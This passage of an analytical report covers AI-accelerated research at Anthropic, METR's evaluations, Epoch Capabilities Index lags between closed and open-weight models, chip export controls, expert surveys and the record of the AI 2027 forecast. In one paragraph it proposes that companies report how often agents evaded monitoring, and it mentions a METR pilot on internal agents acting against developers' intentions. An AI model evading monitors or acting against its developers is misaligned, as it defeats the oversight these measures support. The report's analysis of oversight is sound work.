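McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them, saying that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. If he is right, knowing how to use agents well is part of Anthropic's lead. Publishing those details would then let outsiders judge the danger, but it would also help rivals catch up and intensify the race.

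Anthropic and OpenAI could publish some useful measurements without revealing their methods. The growth models lack data on how research spending is split between staff, experiments and agents. These data would show whether computing power is replacing people or mainly adding to what they do. Figures on how researchers spend their time would show which tasks still delay the rest. If they spend most of their day reviewing agents' work, better review tools would matter more than agents that write more code.

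Outsiders also need to know whether supervision keeps up. Anthropic's count of blocked decisions helps, but a low count could mean either that agents behave well or that the monitor misses misbehavior. It would be more useful for the company to regularly report how many times agents evaded monitoring and how it discovered each case. Comparable figures on the pace of safety research would show whether agents speed it up as much as they speed up the development of new capabilities.

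Outside evaluators are getting better access, at least at Anthropic. In October 2026, the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, and the design of its models remains off limits. McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from the work on acceleration. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

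OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that AI companies track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Each company now chooses its own indicators, so readers cannot compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. METR's estimate of acceleration covers only Anthropic.

Much less is known about the other large developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This is well below Anthropic's share, but the two companies may count differently, and Google has a far larger and older codebase that includes much more than AI research. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined whether agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions,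 not how much they speed up research. Chinese developers do not appear to have published any comparable series.

METR found that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than when they are compared with its own earlier ones. This difference matters for the race because a company that doubles its pace gains nothing on a rival that does the same. Anthropic may have been catching up from a slow start, or it may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals did.

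## Market and benchmark data on how long leads last

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but determining whether Anthropic is pulling away from other developers requires data on all of them. Public test scores, release dates, chip estimates and revenue cover most of the industry, though they leave out unreleased models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

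A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones score close to 100% on an easy one. Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, which makes them hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses these problems with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI applies it to a growing set of benchmarks.

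As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index estimates a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. A model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't automatically give newer models higher scores.

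The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their general ability.

### An acceleration that began before agents

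The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI found this by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The later line is 1.85 times as steep, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

The acceleration is more certain than its date, for which the interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the timing matches only loosely, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the interval ends. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in late 2024, but this is only partial confirmation because both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

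Coding agents cannot have caused an acceleration in 2024, because Anthropic did not release the first preview of Claude Code until February 2025. Any effect of automation would have to appear as a further acceleration, but Epoch AI's analysis ends just as agents became able to work alone for hours.

The shape of the curve would also help distinguish between possible causes. A new training method could produce one bend followed by a steady pace, while feedback from automation should make the curve keep getting steeper. Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, and it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than its method assumes.

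### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which combines internal and external benchmarks. On that version, models made about six months' worth of progress in those two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether this was a fluke or whether it came from an unusually large training run, models picking up general skills for long tasks, or AI starting to speed up AI research.

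Mythos Preview was close to the trend for the whole industry. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's result to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161 points, which Todd thought slightly too high. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and at 15.5 points a year the best model should have reached about 160 by April. Mythos Preview looked exceptional next to Anthropic's earlier models partly because those had been below the trend. Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 in February, when the trend was near 158.

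Todd presented the two versions of the index as rival measurements, but a reader pointed out that the 161 figure came from Anthropic's own data. No independent score was available to show which version was right. Todd also hoped METR's time horizon would help and expected it to be about 40 hours, but METR's tasks were too short to confirm this.

A larger model probably explains much of the rest. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can make such a large increase only occasionally, because each one needs several times as much computing power as the last. The increase also produces progress sooner than it would otherwise have come.

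Automation is the least convincing explanation for this model. Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, but Todd argued that this was too small a gain to have caused the jump. Even for Mythos Preview, Greenblatt estimated a productivity gain of only 1.6 times, which Todd converted into progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret.

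METR later credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration in the year to October 2026. The two judgements are compatible if agents contributed little to Mythos Preview and much more to the models that followed. Those models kept up the faster pace, so the April jump was probably not a fluke. Their pace does not, however, answer Ord's objection about larger training runs.

### How to calculate a calendar lag

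Most estimates of how long leads last compare closed models with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while customers can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls. These comparisons also give a rough idea of China's position, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The simplest method is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first beat it. On 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release. If no better open-weight model had followed, the lag would have grown each day, to more than six months by the end of May. The average lag over all days is therefore higher than the average over release days.

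Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Under its lenient rule, an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

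The capability gap averaged 8 points over the same period. Closed models gain 15.5 points a year, so an 8-point gap represents about six months of progress, which fits the stricter estimate better. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the leaders' agents could complete tasks about three times as long as the followers' agents.

### Why the estimates range from three months to ten

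Other researchers have measured the lag with different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and counts the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model with the same score. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for cybersecurity and reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

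| Estimate | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long attacks |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

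*How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind a comparable closed model when it came out. The lag therefore varies by release, and an estimate made soon after a strong release will be lower than one made just before it.

How long a lead lasts also depends on the type of task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short exercises. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps.

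In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a METR time horizon of 54 minutes, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed more than eight months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2 Thinking was less than seven months behind. METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, but it measures the ability to complete long tasks, which is what matters for automated research. General scores may therefore understate the lead in this skill, and that lead could compound.

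The measured lag also depends on whether developers have seen the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Open-weight developers may tune their models more closely to public tests. Open models also look weaker in a study by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation than in the general scores. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

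### How unreleased models distort the picture

A model that nobody outside the company can test has no public score, which affects the two measures of a lead differently. The measured capability gap is too small as soon as a developer has a better model without a public score. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at roughly 161 points, was about 9 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, while the best model publicly available at the start of that month was only about 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6.

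The calendar lag depends on when the leader first reached the follower's current level. If Google had finished Gemini 3 Pro two months before releasing it, Kimi K2.6 was seven months behind, not five. Followers also take time to release their models, so the error from using release dates partly cancels out, unless leaders hold models back for longer. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that were more capable than any public model. If the delay before release lengthens, it could completely hide a growing lead.

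### Changes at the top

Among American companies, first place has changed hands often. On Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Google and OpenAI took it from each other four times in less than four months:

| Model that took first place | Company | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 |
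| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |

OpenAI extended its lead in April with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 points. Anthropic took first place in June with Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. ProPakistani reports that no Anthropic model had led the index since June 2024.

These leads were too small for the index to measure reliably. GPT-5.4 Pro was 1.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is less than four weeks of progress at the industry's pace, and the margins of error are several points wide. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead after more test results came in. The scores are better evidence that several companies were close than of which one led on a given day.

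In cybersecurity, even a large jump in capability can stop being a lead within weeks. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. But GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview, and *How good is Mythos?* concludes that the two were tied on AISI's tests. OpenAI could hardly have copied a new model in that time. Competitors with similar people, chips and ideas can reach the same level independently, even if each keeps its work secret.

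### How capabilities spread

The lag estimates combine the effects of every channel through which capabilities spread from leaders to followers, so they cannot show how much each channel contributes. The channels start to work at different times, which affects what a leader can do about them.

Rivals can learn what to try from published research, and even from a product launch if it shows that an idea works. OpenAI revealed few details about how it built o1-preview, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 scored 4 points higher than o1-preview and 3 points lower than OpenAI's newer o1. The newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's success to DeepSeek's speed in switching to reasoning models. It describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, as the product of steady work on known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments.

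**Training on a rival's outputs**, or distillation, requires access to the rival's model. The follower sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. A leader can ban suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or delay the release. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, so rivals could not simply buy access and collect answers until Fable 5 came out two months later.

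**Hiring** spreads unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. A researcher can take this knowledge to a rival before the resulting model comes out. If agents take over more of the research, fewer people may know how the best methods work, so hiring could spread less of this knowledge. But agents write down much more of what they do than people do, and a thief or a departing employee could copy those records.

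Open weights let any company start from a finished model. According to Epoch AI, the best models that run on consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less. Open-weight models are also often cheap to run. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A trailing company can sometimes make up for a slightly weaker model by running many more attempts.

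**Theft** of a model's parameters can happen before release, though the thief still needs chips to run the model.

Followers also need much less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computing power used for the original GPT-4, yet it scored 22 points higher. It came within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing power, though the estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative. Within six months, better methods had greatly reduced the computing power needed for the same capability.

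### What spreads slowly

Developers cannot get chips or power from a published paper. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Todd reported in spring 2026 that chip rental prices had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. The increase hurts developers with little money more than those with large contracts or their own hardware.

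According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and almost certainly had much more than Anthropic. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic still led the index six months later, so among companies that all have a great deal of computing power, having the most has not guaranteed the best model.

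Revenue has grown fastest at the two companies that sell the most popular agents. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused the surge by becoming good enough around the release of Opus 4.5. Companies can spend this revenue on computing power for better models, which bring in more revenue.

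This feedback did not keep OpenAI ahead. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion, less than a fifth of OpenAI's. By the end of July 2026 it had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. The companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes Anthropic's figure look larger, but the change is too big to be explained by accounting alone.

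Anthropic has also been catching up in spending. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Outside investment helps a challenger spend at this rate before it has the revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power.

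The gap between these companies and smaller developers is harder to close. Every other dedicated model developer earns less than $1 billion a year, according to You and Bye, who use figures from late 2025 or 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, even when Epoch AI counts indirect income from cloud services and advertising. Agents may therefore have widened the top companies' income lead over most of the field while the ranking at the top kept changing.

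Private data and internal agents may also spread slowly. A company whose agents work for millions of customers learns where they fail and can train on the records it is permitted to use. A rival can rent the agents but not those records. The company's tools for directing thousands of agents also stay in-house. No public data show how large either advantage is.

### What export controls have preserved

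The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep its lead in total computing power. The best Chinese models ended the year about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, and the prediction about computing power has held up better.

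Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

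Chinese developers use Western chips as well as Huawei's. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can also rent advanced chips from cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no customer caps apply to this remote access, and that nobody has published how much China uses. Huawei's output is therefore a better measure of China's manufacturing than of its developers' computing power.

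Loosening the export controls could change the balance quickly. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It opposes such sales because they would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models.

The controls have probably preserved a large lead in hardware, but it has produced a lead of only months in models. Without the controls, the lead in models might have been shorter or disappeared, and there is no comparison group to show which. The hardware lead could still matter more than the model scores suggest, because chips determine how many copies of an agent a country can run.

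### Whether leads have widened

So far, leads between public models have not clearly widened as AI agents have become more autonomous. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to about three months in June 2026. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

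Epoch AI's scores show the gap in points moving up and down as new models arrive:

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | o1 (142.3) | DeepSeek V3 (133.1) | about 9 points |
| End of January 2025 | o1 (142.3) | DeepSeek R1 (139.3) | about 3 points |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Qwen3-235B (145.8) | about 4 points |
| End of November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | Qwen3-235B (145.8) | about 8 points |
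| Average, January to May 2026 | | | 8 points |

The gap has more than doubled if the comparison starts with R1, but it has not increased if the comparison starts a month earlier. The later gap has lasted longer, however, which may be an early sign of widening.

It is also too soon to expect a strong effect. Agents have been able to work for hours without help for only about a year, and every large American developer has them. Followers can rent good agents or download slightly older ones. If everyone speeds up together, the gap in points should stay about the same while the lag in time shrinks. The general scores for 2026 roughly fit this pattern.

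If closed models began to gain 31 points a year while open-weight models continued to gain 15.5, a gap of 8 points would grow to more than 23 within a year, and the lag would rise from about six months to nine. That widening would be large enough to stand out from the noise. If one leading American company were pulling ahead of the others, it would stay in first place through several rounds of releases, by a margin larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

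Private benchmarks and long tasks would probably show the change first, because followers find those hardest to imitate. Cybersecurity is one area to watch. AISI warned in July that its shorter lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months used different tests, so it does not prove that the lag has grown, but a higher figure on the same tests in 2027 would be a warning sign. The dates when companies finish training their models and start using them internally would be even more useful, because they would reveal a lead built on internal agents before any public score did.

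## Expert surveys and forecasts

Much of the evidence on whether agents will soon do most AI research, and whether the first company whose agents do so would stay ahead, consists of what informed people expect. Benchmarks and release dates show only what developers have already achieved.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven had written relevant papers, including defences and critiques of the intelligence explosion. Eight came from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier developer, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

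The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers discussed how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release agents that could do such research, and what governments should do about the risks.

Twenty of the 25 experts named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other AI risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

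It is harder to say how many thought automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. According to the paper, all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research, and the two exceptions disliked the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) made the stronger claim that all but two thought automation could lead to one. Most participants (sixteen) also voiced doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, such as shortages of chips or data.

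Most researchers at frontier developers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because even people can rarely recognise such an idea in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

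Company researchers also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, while one doctoral student said academics who raised them risked looking like crackpots. Each group's situation could influence its views. Company staff have seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved wrong, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take those jobs, and their employers benefit from high expectations. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they see less of the newest systems.

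Recruitment probably favoured people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues searched for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion" and found some participants through a training programme in AI safety. If only 30% of the 157 people who did not take part saw automated research as a severe and urgent risk, the share among everyone invited would be 37%, compared with 80% among participants. Only one author identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the answers to several questions into categories. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

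The participants' answers about secrecy are the most useful for judging whether a lead would last. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Twelve participants pointed out that releasing the models would help competitors, and ten that serving customers takes chips away from research. Ten cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release them, and three thought that job changes, spying and independent discovery would spread the knowledge anyway. Six worried about concentration of power. One former company researcher feared that the first developer to automate research would gain permanent control over AI development.

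### Larger surveys and forecasting panels

Older surveys covered more people but used vaguer questions. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that one argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. That answer doesn't include a date for such an explosion, and respondents gave it before coding agents existed.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power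 with the efficiency of the methods used, so doubling both raises it fourfold.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR then asked them to assume that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the pilot in explaining how uncertain the effect of automated research is.

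The deadline keeps these numbers low because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027. If progress ran at twice the old pace throughout 2027, it would have to run at four times the old pace throughout 2028. Someone who expected a dramatic acceleration in 2029 would still have given a low answer.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed AI progress had become ten times as fast. Many superforecasters thought physical barriers and human intervention would limit the effects of faster AI progress.

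The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month. In late 2025, the panel predicted how well AI models would score on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so solving five was a smaller improvement than it seemed.

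The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which participants predicted a score of 88% on the SWE-bench Verified programming benchmark by the end of 2025. The best model reached 81%. Participants also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

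Wording can distort a panel's answers too. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. Someone could be almost certain that progress would be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

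### What the dated forecasts predict

Several well-known forecasts are for 2027 or 2028, but they concern different events. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict a "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the same milestone but is less confident.

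| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | Recursive self-improvement, which Clark has defined as a system developing its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | Agents complete AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
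| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all tasks in every non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of these forecasts can come true without the others. By mid-2028, agents might finish half of all well-specified three-month projects, and OpenAI might announce its automated researcher, but Clark's event would not have happened if people still chose the projects and approved every new model. The panel's date is much later partly because its event covers every desk job, from law to accounting, and requires AI to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

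OpenAI's 2028 date is a target, and the company defines the milestone and decides when it has reached it. It declared its "research intern" goal met while agents still needed human help with most longer tasks. Reaching the target would therefore be weak evidence of how fast research had become.

The forecasts from OpenAI, Clark, and Chan and colleagues are also less independent than they look, because Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. They have better information than outsiders, but their companies need investors and recruits who expect rapid progress. That does not make their forecasts wrong, and much of the paper is about dangers that could bring stricter regulation.

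Chan and colleagues get their date by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, which they say have doubled about every three months since 2024. In November 2026, METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 47 working weeks by July 2028. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about seven weeks. The forecast therefore depends less on the exact pace than on whether a 50% success rate on scored tasks carries over to real research.

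Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or topple the government. The magazine calls his view an outlier, since most people who fear such outcomes still think they are years away.

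These forecasters were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Mowshowitz worries that some of them are overreacting. He also thinks the companies' earlier statements should have persuaded them months before.

### How "AI 2027" has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of a race to automate research, and it is old enough to check against events. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds agents to speed up its own research so that it can beat its American rivals and China. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

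The *AI 2027* authors did not all expect its scenario to happen in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because progress could be delayed by many years and could hardly arrive much sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

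*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so progress expected to take 13 months took 20. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

The predictions about research speed-up scored poorly at first. The forecasters concluded that AI was speeding up research at the end of 2025 only about as much as they had thought it already was when they published the scenario. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the low score mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting level, not slower growth since then.

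That verdict changed within nine months. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software progress by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's November estimates imply that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of the scenario.

An overall speed-up of 1.7 can be ahead of a software speed-up of 1.9 because overall progress also includes the effect of larger computers. If software accounts for half of progress, improving software 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would require software to improve 2.4 times as fast. On Ord's more cautious reading of the same benchmark scores, AI makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which corresponds to a software speed-up of 1.6 and would put reality behind the scenario.

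Time horizons are evidence against the scenario. One of the authors' original models, set to the scenario's pace, gave a horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's latest estimate is one working week at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter than at 50%. If METR is right about Anthropic, agents are speeding up research more than the authors expected, but the tasks they can complete are much shorter than expected.

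AI 2027 overestimated the leading company's advantage. It placed the rivals of its fictional company, OpenBrain, three to nine months behind. By February 2026, its authors estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. One reader objected that even this assumed too clear an order, because different companies were ahead in different areas. With a lead that short, a company has little time to benefit from better research agents before its rivals have similar ones.

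The scenario's revenue predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. The prediction for the leading company in 2026 is $55 billion, which Anthropic had reportedly passed by the end of July.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside tally from April 2026, covers the 53 predictions its author could identify. It rates 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were just emerging or could not yet be tested. The author thought the risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them.

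### How the authors revised their dates

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
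| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The later dates came largely from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which assumed that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. Newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast was now for autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

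*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the first move back. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by more than six months, although no measurement shows which requirement is right.

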